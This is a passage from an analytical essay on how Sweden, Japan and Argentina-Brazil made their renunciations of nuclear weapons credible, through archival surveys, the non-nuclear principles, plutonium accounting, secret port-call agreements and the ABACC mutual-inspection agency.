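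At first, inspectors could check only part of Sweden's nuclear material. From 1960 to 1972, American officials inspected material that had come from the United States. The IAEA then took over those inspections, but it did not begin to check all of Sweden's nuclear material until 1975. For about five years after Sweden ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other countries had no comprehensive inspections to rely on.

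The United States had other grounds for confidence. In April 1960 the National Security Council decided not to supply Sweden with nuclear warheads, which Swedish officials had been asking about since 1954. It also considered whether Sweden would build its own, and thought this unlikely because a bomb would cost too much for a small country and would depend on American materials and equipment. Washington was relying on Sweden's dependence well before Sweden made any promise. Seaborg's question three years later suggests that some suspicion remained.

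Evidence of what Soviet leaders believed is much weaker. Cole reports a Soviet warning that there was no such thing as a "neutral" nuclear deterrent. Swedish leaders concluded that having the bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between the superpowers. The warning suggests that the Soviet Union opposed a Swedish bomb, but we can't tell from it whether Soviet leaders later believed that Sweden had given it up.

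Sweden's disarmament diplomacy probably persuaded fewer people than its reputation suggests, at least in the early years. Under Alva Myrdal, Sweden became a prominent member of the disarmament committee that met in Geneva from 1962, while FOA, its defence research institute, was still studying how to make a bomb. A government could evidently campaign for disarmament while keeping its option to build a bomb, so the campaign was weak evidence of Sweden's intentions.

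The open debate made it harder for Sweden to change its mind later. Years of speeches helped to create strong anti-nuclear feeling among Swedes, and Cole argues that politicians came to fear the consequences of building a weapon. The debate was also harder to fake than a diplomatic speech, because a government planning to deceive its rivals would have had little reason to let thousands of its citizens organise against the weapon it wanted.

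### Opening the archives

Sweden's account of its own past came much later, beginning in 1985 with a series of articles by Larsson in the technical magazine *Ny Teknik*. He alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had deceived parliament and the public by secretly pursuing weapons design and plutonium production under the name of protection research.

The government appointed Olof Forssberg, the chief lawyer at the defence ministry, to investigate. Forssberg had full access to FOA's archive and reported in 1987 that Larsson was wrong on almost every point. He found that FOA had obeyed its instructions and that parliament had never banned all research that might help in making a bomb. But he confirmed that preserving the freedom to build a bomb had been an important secondary motive until 1968.

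This inquiry was of limited use to a sceptic, because a government lawyer had cleared the government using papers that stayed secret until 1995. Jonter went through the same papers after their release. He thought Larsson had exaggerated, since a parliamentary committee was entitled to see the secret information, but he also thought Forssberg was wrong to say that FOA had never crossed the line.

Jonter was working on a historical survey that Sweden's nuclear regulator, SKI, began in 1998. Sweden had just signed the Additional Protocol, and SKI decided to report on past nuclear work as well, although the protocol does not require it. The IAEA accepted the survey as a support task in 2000 and hoped to learn how a state's history could help it judge whether a declaration was complete. For example, if inspectors find traces of plutonium in a disused laboratory, they need to know whether the traces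 could date from the 1960s.

The survey combined several kinds of evidence:

- Laws, treaties and supply agreements established who had been allowed to do what, and which foreign inspectors had visited.
- Archives in Sweden and abroad, together with interviews, were used to reconstruct the weapons research and the links between FOA and AB Atomenergi.
- A list of reactors and laboratories identified where people had handled plutonium, enriched uranium and heavy water.
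- Material records gave an account of how much of each substance the two organisations had held and where it went.

Some of the accounts are very detailed. FOA kept two grams of plutonium in samples until 1986, then sent them to Uppsala University. It poured its last 7 kg of heavy water down the drain.

Larger quantities are harder to reconcile. The survey gives AB Atomenergi's largest stock of heavy water as 202 tonnes, but lists later shipments to Canada and the United States totalling about 213 tonnes. FOA kept no detailed records of nuclear material before 1956, and Jonter considers it almost impossible to establish how much uranium and heavy water FOA used before then.

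The survey's sponsor, SKI, also had an interest in the result, since its stated main objective was to show the IAEA that all weapons work had stopped. Some documents also remained secret. However, Jonter published conclusions that embarrassed earlier governments, and he listed the archives so that others could check them. Suppliers' records offer a further check, because a Swedish official who altered the figure for a shipment to Canada could not alter the Canadian copy.

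Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began similar surveys with SKI's help, and Finland carried out its own. Such surveys are most useful for showing what happened to old material and equipment, but they cannot bind a future government. Sweden's also came 30 years after it had asked others to believe its renunciation. Removing material, as Sweden did when it transferred plutonium to the United States in 2012, does more to delay a government that changes its mind.

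### Ban or moratorium?

Cole judged in 1996 that Sweden's decision was closer to a moratorium than to a permanent ban. He argued that Sweden could still make nuclear weapons, so the important question was what circumstances might lead it to try.

Those circumstances have changed. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, just as many Europeans were starting to doubt American protection. In January 2026 the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article calling for a debate on Swedish nuclear weapons. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, attributes the call to fears that American policy had become unpredictable and that French and British politics might also turn against Sweden. The article proposed that Sweden lead a Nordic discussion, partly because of its earlier weapons work.

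The government has looked to its allies' weapons instead. In January Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson confirmed that Sweden had held very early talks with France and Britain about nuclear cooperation (Breaking Defense, 2026). In February the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that Sweden should allow nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, according to *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (Gotkowska, 2026). A French-Swedish nuclear steering group met for the first time on 23 April (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group*). In October Sweden sent Gripen fighters to Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet, 2026, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*).

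A SIPRI researcher criticised the policy at an event in parliament in November, arguing that nuclear deterrence was unsustainable and brought risks for Sweden.

These steps do not break Sweden's promise not to build a bomb, but they support Cole's view that the promise depends on circumstances. Swedish officers found it easier to give up the weapon in the 1960s because they believed the United States would protect them, and the idea of a Swedish bomb has returned now that this belief is weaker.

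Even if Sweden changed its policy, it would need a long time to produce a weapon. *Nordic Nukes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Nordic bomb as a theoretical fallback. Building one would require withdrawal from the NPT, decades of investment in an independent production chain, and a political consensus that no Nordic country has. Wohlstetter's much shorter estimate was for a first bomb, which needs far less than a lasting arsenal. But Sweden never built its reprocessing plant, and it has sent most of its heavy water abroad. If a future government decided to build a bomb, other countries would probably have years to notice and respond.

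## Why have Japan's non-nuclear principles convinced some states and not others?

Japan has not tried to build a nuclear weapon since the Second World War, so it had less to explain about its past than Sweden did. But it has far more plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, and it might want nuclear weapons to deter its nuclear-armed neighbours, China, Russia and North Korea. Most governments nevertheless accept Japan's promise, though China says it has doubts and both Koreas have voiced concern.

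### A policy with laws behind it

In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into Japan. Sato was negotiating for the return of Okinawa, where the United States kept nuclear weapons. *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu 2026) explains that strong anti-nuclear feeling in Japan helped ensure that the islands came back in 1972 without those weapons. Japan continued to rely on American nuclear forces for protection. *Беспринципная политика* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes this reliance as the other half of Sato's bargain.

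The Diet endorsed the three principles in a 1971 resolution. Five years later, a committee of its lower house told the government to follow them "under all circumstances". But the Diet never made them law, so they remain a policy that a cabinet could change if it was willing to face parliament and the voters.

Japan has other commitments that are harder to escape:

| Commitment | What it rules out | How Japan could escape it | Who checks from outside |
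|---|---|---|---|
| Three non-nuclear principles, 1967 | Possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons | The cabinet adopts a new policy | Nobody |
| Atomic Energy Basic Law, 1956 | Using nuclear energy for anything but peaceful purposes | The Diet amends the law | Nobody |
| NPT, signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976 | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Japan withdraws on ninety days' notice | The IAEA |
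| Agreements with foreign suppliers | Using their material or equipment for weapons | Japan breaks the agreement and risks losing its supplies | Suppliers and the IAEA |

Japan's most important supply agreement is with the United States and took effect in 1988. It lets Japan reprocess fuel of American origin without asking permission each time. If Japan exploded a nuclear device, the United States could end the agreement and demand the return of what it had supplied.

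The Basic Law and the NPT legally prevent Japan from building a nuclear weapon, so a cabinet could drop all three principles without making one legal. The constitution is less of an obstacle than its pacifist reputation suggests, since Japanese governments have held since the 1950s that it would not forbid a minimal nuclear force for self-defence.

The third principle has no such support. The NPT forbids Japan from controlling a nuclear weapon, but it does not stop an American submarine from docking in Japan with one on board. Almost all the debate about the principles, in the 1960s and again now, has been about the third, while foreign doubts about whether Japan will stay without a bomb concern the first two.

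### Forty-four tonnes of plutonium

Japan has little uranium of its own, and its governments decided early on to recover plutonium from spent fuel and burn it in reactors. A pilot reprocessing plant opened at Tokai in 1977 and has since closed. A commercial enrichment plant operates at Rokkasho, in the north. The large reprocessing plant next to it was due to be finished in 1997, but its owner has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press's *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan*. Meanwhile, British and French plants did most of the separation, so most of the plutonium is still in Europe.

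The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), a government body, put Japan's total plutonium holdings at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tonnes of this was held in Japan, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025) lists 8.6 tonnes in the country a year earlier.

| End of year | In Japan | Abroad | Total |
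|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.6 tonnes | 35.8 tonnes | 44.4 tonnes |
| 2025 | 9.9 tonnes | about 34.5 tonnes | 44.4 tonnes |

Japan separated no plutonium in 2025 and put no new plutonium fuel into its reactors. The rise in plutonium held in Japan presumably came from fuel that European plants had made from Japan's plutonium and shipped back.

The 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in Japan amount to more than 1,200 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Plutonium from power reactors is less convenient for weapons than plutonium made for them, but the IAEA applies the same threshold to both.

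Japan has a policy of holding no plutonium without a specific purpose, and in 2018 it promised to reduce its stock (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2025). The stock was then about 47 tonnes and has since fallen by less than 3 tonnes. It has lately almost stopped falling, and the Commission attributes one recent reduction, of about 0.05 tonnes, to radioactive decay in its March 2026 forecast.

A suspicious neighbour can read these figures as hedging. They also fit a fuel programme that went wrong: the plant to separate plutonium ran decades late, and the reactors to burn it either started slowly or were shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The second explanation fits some details better, because a government that wanted a bomb would need only a small fraction of this plutonium and would be unlikely to leave more than three-quarters of the stock in Britain and France. But a government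 could begin with a fuel programme and later come to value the option of building a bomb, and no one can tell from the size of the stock whether that has happened.

Japan has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994, in more detail than the international guidelines require. Critics think the reports have become less useful. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, written for an anti-nuclear group, Matsukubo complains that the government used to list each facility and process but has combined the holdings of its two main nuclear operators since 2022. IAEA inspectors still receive the detailed accounts, but the public and foreign analysts depend on what Japan publishes and can now check less for themselves.

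### What can inspectors establish?

Japan accepted the Additional Protocol in 1999, and the IAEA first drew its broader conclusion about the country in 2004. That conclusion is strong evidence against a secret programme because it covers undeclared activity as well as declared plants.

Inspectors cannot account for every gram at a plant that handles plutonium by the tonne. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that the Tokai plant had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel should have contained, a shortfall of about 3 per cent. They attributed it to losses to waste, radioactive decay and errors in the original estimates. The IAEA did not conclude that anyone had diverted the material, but the shortfall equalled about 25 significant quantities, and Japan took years to explain it.

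Rokkasho would make this problem larger because it is designed to separate roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent measurement error could put the accounts out by 70 kg, or nearly nine significant quantities, even if nobody had taken any. Inspectors therefore add cameras, seals, instruments inside the process and their own on-site laboratory, so that a thief would have to defeat several systems at once.

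Even perfect accounts of Japan's plutonium could not show what Japan will do with it later. If Japan decided to build a weapon, it would still have to design, build and probably test the rest of it, and inspectors would notice if the plutonium went missing. But other governments would have much less time to react than if Japan had no separated plutonium.

### The secret studies

Between 1968 and 1970, while Prime Minister Sato was promoting the three principles, he also had scholars secretly examine whether Japan could and should produce nuclear weapons. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, and Japan was under pressure to sign the NPT. The scholars, who did the study for a cabinet office, concluded that Japan was technically able to make plutonium weapons. They advised against it because a bomb would be expensive, isolate the country and do little to protect a population crowded into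 a few large cities.

Foreign ministry officials wrote a more damaging document in 1969. Their planning paper recommended that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical ability to make them, which is almost exactly what analysts now call hedging. The paper recorded the views of a group of officials, and the cabinet did not adopt it as policy. Japanese newspapers disclosed both documents in 1994.

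The studies showed that a prime minister could publicly renounce the bomb while privately keeping the question open. A declaration like Sato's was therefore weak evidence of the government's intentions, just as Sweden's disarmament diplomacy was. But the scholars rejected the bomb because they judged that its disadvantages outweighed its benefits, which gave outsiders some reason to believe Japan. They wrote their report for ministers, not foreign governments, so they had little reason to make Japan look more peaceful than it was.

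That reasoning, however, assumed that Japan could rely on the United States for protection. A future government could go through the same arguments and reach a different answer if the American guarantee failed.

### The ships

Japan broke the third principle in practice for decades. The security treaty of 1960 required the United States to consult Japan before making major changes to its military equipment there. According to Kuramitsu, Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi and President Dwight Eisenhower secretly agreed that this requirement would not cover nuclear weapons passing through Japan, as they had since 1953. Sato and President Richard Nixon made another secret deal in 1969 that could have allowed the weapons back into Okinawa in an extreme emergency.

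The arrangement relied on American officials refusing to confirm or deny that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons. They also took "introduction" to mean stationing weapons on Japanese soil, so in their view a port call did not count. Japanese governments could tell the Diet that the United States had never asked to bring nuclear weapons in, and that none had therefore come. American ships that might have been carrying them kept calling at Japanese ports until the United States finished removing such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines in 1992.

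An opposition party won power in 2009 and opened the files. In March 2010 an expert panel appointed by the foreign ministry confirmed a tacit understanding about port calls. The panel was more cautious than Kuramitsu about 1960, finding that the two governments had understood the treaty differently and that Japan had later chosen not to press the point. It also doubted that the Okinawa deal had bound later prime ministers, because Sato seems to have kept the document privately.

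The ships damaged Japan's credibility more than the studies did, because a government can consider a weapon and reject it without lying, but successive Japanese governments misled parliament about what was happening in their own harbours. They could do so because nobody inspected the ships, and the only other people who knew for certain were Americans, whose policy was to say nothing.

The first two principles, against possessing and producing nuclear weapons, lost much less credibility than the third. The visiting weapons were American and stayed under American control, and Japan admitted them because it wanted their protection. The secret arrangement was therefore evidence that Japan had found a substitute for its own bomb. Its exposure is also mildly reassuring about the future, because it showed that a new governing party had good reason to reveal what its rivals had hidden. A prime minister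 who started a secret weapons programme would run the same risk of exposure after losing an election.

### Why do most governments believe Japan?

Japan's nuclear suppliers treat it as trustworthy, although by Volpe's argument that a state becomes harder to believe as it gets closer to a bomb, Japan should have great trouble reassuring anyone. The United States has let Japan reprocess American-origin fuel for decades, and allowed the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement to continue when its first thirty years ended in 2018. Few other countries without nuclear weapons have had as much freedom.

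One common explanation is that Japan doesn't need a bomb because the United States protects it. Just after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, former prime minister Shinzo Abe suggested that Japan discuss a closer form of that protection called "nuclear sharing", in which an ally hosts American weapons and helps prepare to use them. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's security group studied the idea that March and called it unrealistic, concluding that hosting the weapons would bring more risk than benefit. If the party would not host American bombs even at a moment of alarm, it probably wanted Japanese ones even less.

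The alliance also gives the United States a way to punish Japan, which would risk losing US protection if it built a bomb. But an alliance alone is not enough, since South Korea had one too when it sought plutonium in the early 1970s. An alliance's effect depends on how far the ally trusts the guarantee, and Kuramitsu notes growing fears in Japan that the United States could retreat from its alliances.

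Public opinion is another explanation. Support for the three principles has been fairly steady, although the answer depends on the poll:

| Poll | For keeping the principles | For revising or reviewing them |
|---|---|---|
| *Asahi*, August 2025 | 69% | – |
| University of Tokyo, September 2025 | about 60% | – |
| *Nikkei*, December 2025 | 46% | 39% |
| *Asahi*, April 2026 | 75% | 21% |

Kuramitsu reports the first three polls, and Johnson (2026) reports the last in *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*. The polls asked about the principles as a whole, so they probably understate opposition to building a bomb. Someone who wants to let American submarines dock might answer that the principles need revising but still oppose a Japanese bomb.

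Voters can severely punish a government for openly changing policy. Kishi lost office in 1960 after forcing the revised security treaty through parliament against huge protests. But voters are a much weaker check on what they don't know about, as the port calls showed, and a weapons programme would start in secret. Inspectors are the better protection against that, because they can look for a hidden programme.

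Economists and diplomats often add that breaking its promise would do Japan serious harm. Japan imports its uranium, and its suppliers could cut it off, but it could bear the loss of reactor fuel alone. After Fukushima, it ran no reactors for almost two years, from 2013 to 2015, and replaced the electricity with imported gas, coal and oil. Wider sanctions and a break with the United States would be more dangerous for a country that depends on trade. Nobody can say how severe these would be, because other governments might hesitate to punish so large an economy, especially if China had given Japan an obvious reason to arm.

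The economic explanation therefore also depends on the alliance. Inspection gives foreign governments good reason to think Japan is not building a bomb now. Their confidence about the next ten or twenty years depends mostly on the United States remaining a protector that Japan would not want to lose, and to a lesser degree on Japanese voters.

### Why do China and the Koreas doubt it?

Chinese officials can read the same IAEA reports and opinion polls as everyone else, but they see Japan's alliance with the United States differently. American and Australian officials see American weapons as the reason Japan has none of its own. Chinese officials see those weapons as a threat in themselves, and to them a Japan that helps the United States use them is not obviously renouncing anything.

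In 2014 China complained about several hundred kilograms of plutonium, some of it weapons-grade, that Japan had received from abroad for a research reactor. Japan shipped 331 kg to the United States in 2016. Removing the most worrying material answered that specific complaint and meant Japan would need longer to build a bomb, but it did little to satisfy China, which kept objecting to the much larger stock of plutonium from power reactors.

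Chinese leaders may also exaggerate their doubts. Kuramitsu warns that China could use the debate in Japan to deflect criticism of its own secretive nuclear build-up. Public statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. If they expected a Japanese bomb, they would probably be planning for it, but newspaper columns do not reveal whether they are.

South Korea is a better test of the alliance explanation because it too is under American protection. Yet, like China, it has usually objected when Japan considered revising the principles. In 2012, South Koreans were alarmed when the Diet amended the Atomic Energy Basic Law to include "national security" among its aims, though Japanese ministers insisted that the law still allowed only peaceful uses. Memories of Japan's colonial rule from 1910 to 1945 make many Koreans slow to trust Japan. South Korea also resents that its agreement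 with the United States has given it less freedom to reprocess fuel than Japan has had.

North Korea has also objected, but it is openly hostile to Japan and has nuclear weapons, so its complaints are weak evidence of whether Japan's promise is believable.

### The review of 2025 and 2026

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long disliked the third principle. In a 2024 book she called it "not realistic" for a country that expected American nuclear protection. As a cabinet minister in 2022, she had objected to a sentence in the National Security Strategy saying that the policy of adhering to the principles would not change, according to Kosuke Takahashi's *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026).

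Takaichi then brought forward a revision of that strategy and two other defence documents. On 11 November 2025 a member of the Diet asked whether the new versions would still mention the principles. She said the government maintained them "as a policy guideline at this stage" and that it was too early to discuss the text. A month later an official who advised her on security caused an uproar by saying, as a personal opinion, that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

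Takaichi kept to the same position the following August. On the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, she told reporters in the city that the government upheld the principles as a fundamental policy and would meet its duties under the NPT, but she refused to speculate about the wording of the documents (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press Regarding Her Attendance*).

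The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *Takaichi's nuclear ambiguity signals Japan's remilitarization drive* (2026) contrasted Takaichi's description of present policy with the clearer pledges of earlier prime ministers. Once repeating the principles had become routine, leaving out a few words could reduce trust in Japan's leaders, even though the repetition had earned them little.

On 14 October 2026 Takaichi told a Diet committee that the wording was still open to discussion. Shinichi Isa, an opposition lawmaker, had argued that neither a prime minister nor a cabinet decision could overturn the principles, as 日本時事新聞's *公明・伊佐氏、非核三原則「持ち込ませず」の見直し論ただす* (2026) reports. A cabinet probably could do so legally, since no statute prevents it, but Isa argued that fifty years of parliamentary resolutions had made the principles more than an ordinary policy.

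The disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki, in *非核三原則と原潜* (2026), notes that Takaichi has ruled out both a Japanese bomb and nuclear sharing, so the dispute is about port calls. The dispute has returned because the United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines and plans to deploy it by around 2034. Since 1992 American ships have had no such weapons to bring into Japanese harbours, so Japan could keep its promise not to let nuclear weapons in without harming the alliance. Once the new missile is deployed, Japan will have a reason to break that promise again, at a time when satellite images and amateur analysts make secrecy harder.

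Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reports that in November the government was leaning towards a compromise that would keep the three principles but write down an exception for emergencies. The idea comes from Katsuya Okada, the foreign minister at the time of the 2010 panel. He told the Diet that if Japan could not be kept safe without a temporary port call by a nuclear-armed ship, the government of the day would have to decide, stake its survival on the decision and explain it to the public. Every government since, including Takaichi's, has accepted that answer.

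Some ruling-party lawmakers think the exception would have almost no practical effect, according to *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a report in the newspaper *Sankei*. A foreign ministry official quoted in the same summary thought the risks outweighed the benefits because of how other countries would react. In a local television report, NCC's *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026), a 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing objected that once an exception exists, it gains force of its own.

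There is a reasonable case that the change would make a Japanese bomb less likely. Kuramitsu argues that a more credible American guarantee would lower Japan's incentive to seek its own weapons. An open rule about port calls would also be more honest than the old secrecy. Chinese commentators draw the opposite conclusion. Lu's (2026) column for the Xinhua news agency, *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, calls the plan "salami-slicing" and the easiest first step towards Japan's own nuclear ambitions, and cites the Cold War port calls as a precedent. Sun's (2026) Global Times article, *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording*, quotes an expert who saw the talk of wording as a way to hide Japan's real intent.

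The exception would not bring Japan technically closer to a bomb, but other changes under discussion could make its intentions harder to read. The government is considering deleting a reference to the principles from the preamble of its arms export rules, according to *高市早苗盼望實踐？* (2026), which summarizes a Kyodo news agency report. It may also drop a sentence there saying that Japan will not become a military power that threatens others. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the government also decided not to send even an observer to a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons that began on 30 November.

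The most important proposal for inspectors may be one about nuclear-powered submarines. A draft from the government's expert panel would keep the "basic philosophy" of the three principles but ask the government to decide whether to build such submarines, according to *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026). They need not carry nuclear weapons, but some designs run on highly enriched uranium. If Japan built them, the IAEA might have to account for naval fuel that it could not routinely inspect, and Japan's credibility has rested partly on inspectors seeing everything.

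The panel was due to hold its last meeting as early as 7 December, and the government planned to adopt the documents in the second half of the month. As of 6 December 2026, the government had not published the final wording.

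## How did Argentina and Brazil come to inspect each other?

Unlike Sweden and Japan, which mostly had to convince states that were stronger or already had the bomb, Argentina and Brazil also had to convince each other. In the late 1970s both were military dictatorships that refused to join the NPT and were starting to enrich uranium in secret plants closed to foreign inspectors. Since 1992, inspectors from each country have checked the other's nuclear material. They work for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which is still the only joint body of its kind.

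### How close did either country come to a bomb?

The two countries had long competed for influence in South America, but their armies had not fought since 1828. Nuclear technology became part of the competition, and Argentina led at first. Its Atucha I power reactor, which started up in 1974, ran on natural uranium, so Argentina didn't need to buy enriched fuel. Brazil had ordered an American reactor that required enriched fuel. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with eight more reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing.

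The United States opposed the German sale even though it came with IAEA safeguards. The German enrichment process also turned out to be uncompetitive. In 1978 a new American law cut off nuclear exports to countries that kept some of their plants closed to inspectors. Nuclear officials from Argentina and Brazil later blamed this law for pushing their countries into secret enrichment.

Argentina chose Pilcaniyeu, a remote village in Patagonia, for a plant to enrich uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous membranes. In Brazil, each armed service started its own programme. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) describes how the navy built centrifuges, the air force experimented with lasers, and the army planned a graphite reactor of the kind France had used to make plutonium for its first bomb. Only the navy, whose official aim was to fuel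 a submarine, succeeded.

Brazil's leaders wanted to be able to make a nuclear explosive, but it is less clear that they wanted a weapon. President Ernesto Geisel told his National Security Council that the government did not intend to build nuclear weapons but should leave the option open. In November 1984 a secret council document, approved by the president at the time, listed nuclear explosives among the programme's objectives and called their purpose peaceful. The general who signed it said years later that the explosives could have been used to dig a canal.

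Argentina and Brazil had both insisted on a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions when Latin American states negotiated the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons from the region. A nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, so a promise to give up only weapons offered neighbours little reassurance. Neither country had brought the treaty into force on its own territory.

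Each country also watched the other. In 1981 a Brazilian study warned that Argentina could make a nuclear device sooner than Brazil. A year later Brazilian intelligence officers in Buenos Aires called Argentina the Third World's strongest candidate to join the nuclear powers, but concluded it was not then building a bomb.

Goldemberg and colleagues find no evidence that either country ever had a real programme to produce weapons. They think both limited themselves to technology that would have prepared them to build a device later, a strategy now called hedging. They are not neutral, since Goldemberg ran science policy for the Brazilian president who ended the secret programme, and his co-author Feu Alvim later led ABACC. But the documents fit their conclusion fairly well, at least for Brazil, since Argentina has released fewer of its files.

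### The dams and the reactors

For most of the 1970s, a dispute over the Paraná River divided the governments of Argentina and Brazil. Brazil and Paraguay were planning the enormous Itaipu dam a few miles from Argentina's border, and Argentina feared it would reduce the flow to a dam of its own downstream.

Nuclear engineers stayed in touch regardless. In June 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, Atucha's director, Jorge Cosentino, showed a delegation from Brazil's war college around the plant. He said that the reactor's plutonium was under safeguards and that Argentina had no plans to separate it, and he invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn any details they wanted. Cosentino also argued that cooperation would answer foreign accusations that either country wanted a bomb, according to *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history that draws on archives in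 Argentina, Brazil and Germany. Brazil's foreign minister passed the idea to Geisel, who wrote on the memorandum that it would have to wait for "the resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu.

Outsiders were already proposing inspections. In 1974 the West German diplomat Werner Ungerer suggested a South American inspectorate called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom, the European nuclear agency, but Brazil wasn't persuaded. In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and monitor each other's plants without joining the NPT. Argentine diplomats liked the plan, partly because it might ease a quarrel with Canada, one of Argentina's main suppliers, over safeguards. Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's opinion, and the Carter administration was also sceptical. Findley's proposal contained the central idea of ABACC fourteen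 years before the two governments adopted it.

In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels that allowed both dams to go ahead. Seven months later the military governments of Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. It provided for joint research and exchanges of experts, and officials discussed trading Argentine uranium for heavy reactor parts from Brazil. Neither side promised to give up nuclear explosives or let in inspectors, and both continued to enrich uranium in secret.

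The Falklands War of 1982 brought Argentina and Brazil closer. Brazil was officially neutral, but it handled Argentina's consular affairs in Britain and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. Both countries' armed forces began to plan more for threats from outside the continent than for a war with each other. A British nuclear-powered submarine had sunk the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, and Brazil's navy concluded from this that it needed such submarines too.

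### Visits to the secret plants

In November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, after first telling Brazil's president. Brazil did the same in 1987, when President José Sarney told his Argentine counterpart before announcing that Brazil could enrich uranium too, and neither announcement caused a crisis.

By then civilians governed both countries. Raúl Alfonsín, who became president of Argentina in December 1983, wanted mutual inspections and raised the idea with Brazil's incoming government in March 1985. In May his foreign minister formally proposed a system covering only the two countries and independent of the IAEA. Alfonsín hoped to give the world sufficient guarantees without joining the NPT, which both countries considered unfair. A Brazilian ambassador, Rubens Barbosa, noticed that the system would also benefit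 Argentina by making its uninspected plants look more legitimate.

Sarney liked the idea but had to be careful with Brazil's armed forces, which still controlled much of the nuclear work. In November 1985 the two presidents met at Iguaçu, on the border, and issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. It set up a commission of officials and experts. Over the next three years the presidents agreed to exchange information and visits.

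They made the most important visits themselves:

- In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu to see the enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret.
- In April 1988 Sarney took Alfonsín to the navy's centre at Iperó, near São Paulo, where Brazil was enriching uranium with centrifuges.
- Later in 1988 Sarney visited the nuclear centre at Ezeiza, outside Buenos Aires, where Argentina had been building a reprocessing plant.

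Each government learned where the other's most sensitive plants were and what kind of technology they used. Armed forces that expected a war would have been reluctant to reveal that. But nobody on these tours weighed the uranium or audited the records, as inspectors would. The hosts also chose the sites, and the presidents' tours did not include the air force base at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, which the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* had described in August 1986 as a possible nuclear test site.

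Brazil's 1988 constitution permitted nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, but Brazil still regarded some nuclear explosions as peaceful, and the shaft at Cachimbo stayed open for two more years.

Some foreign governments did not find this reassuring. Observers in the United States and Western Europe at first feared that Argentina and Brazil were working together on a bomb. Two states suspected of seeking nuclear weapons can look more dangerous to outsiders when they share nuclear technology.

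### Why they created an agency

The successors of Alfonsín and Sarney went much further. Fernando Collor, who took office in Brazil in March 1990, ended the armed forces' secret programme but kept the submarine project under civilian oversight. In September he flew to Cachimbo and threw a symbolic spadeful of lime into the shaft. According to Goldemberg and colleagues, an investigation found no significant weapons work in any of the military laboratories.

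On 28 November 1990 Collor and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced a common system for accounting for all nuclear material in both countries. The experts drafting it had assumed that each country's nuclear energy commission would inspect the other's plants. The presidents surprised them by asking for a separate organisation to carry out the inspections.

According to Marco Marzo, one of the experts and now ABACC's secretary, Brazilian officials who found uranium missing in Argentina would in effect be accusing Argentina on Brazil's behalf, and a bookkeeping mistake could become a diplomatic incident. A joint agency could investigate first. It would also stand between the two countries and the IAEA, whose inspectors some Brazilians suspected of industrial espionage. Bernadino Campos, a Brazilian naval officer, compared the agency to cotton wool packed between two crystals.

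Collor and Menem signed the treaty creating ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. The treaty banned nuclear explosives of every kind, on the ground that peaceful and military devices are technically indistinguishable, and so closed the gap for peaceful explosions. In December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement that put all the countries' nuclear material under international safeguards. The agreement came into force in March 1994, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco took effect in both countries the same year. Argentina and Brazil had always called the NPT discriminatory, and they had been inspecting each other for years by the time Argentina joined it in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

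### Engineers or presidents?

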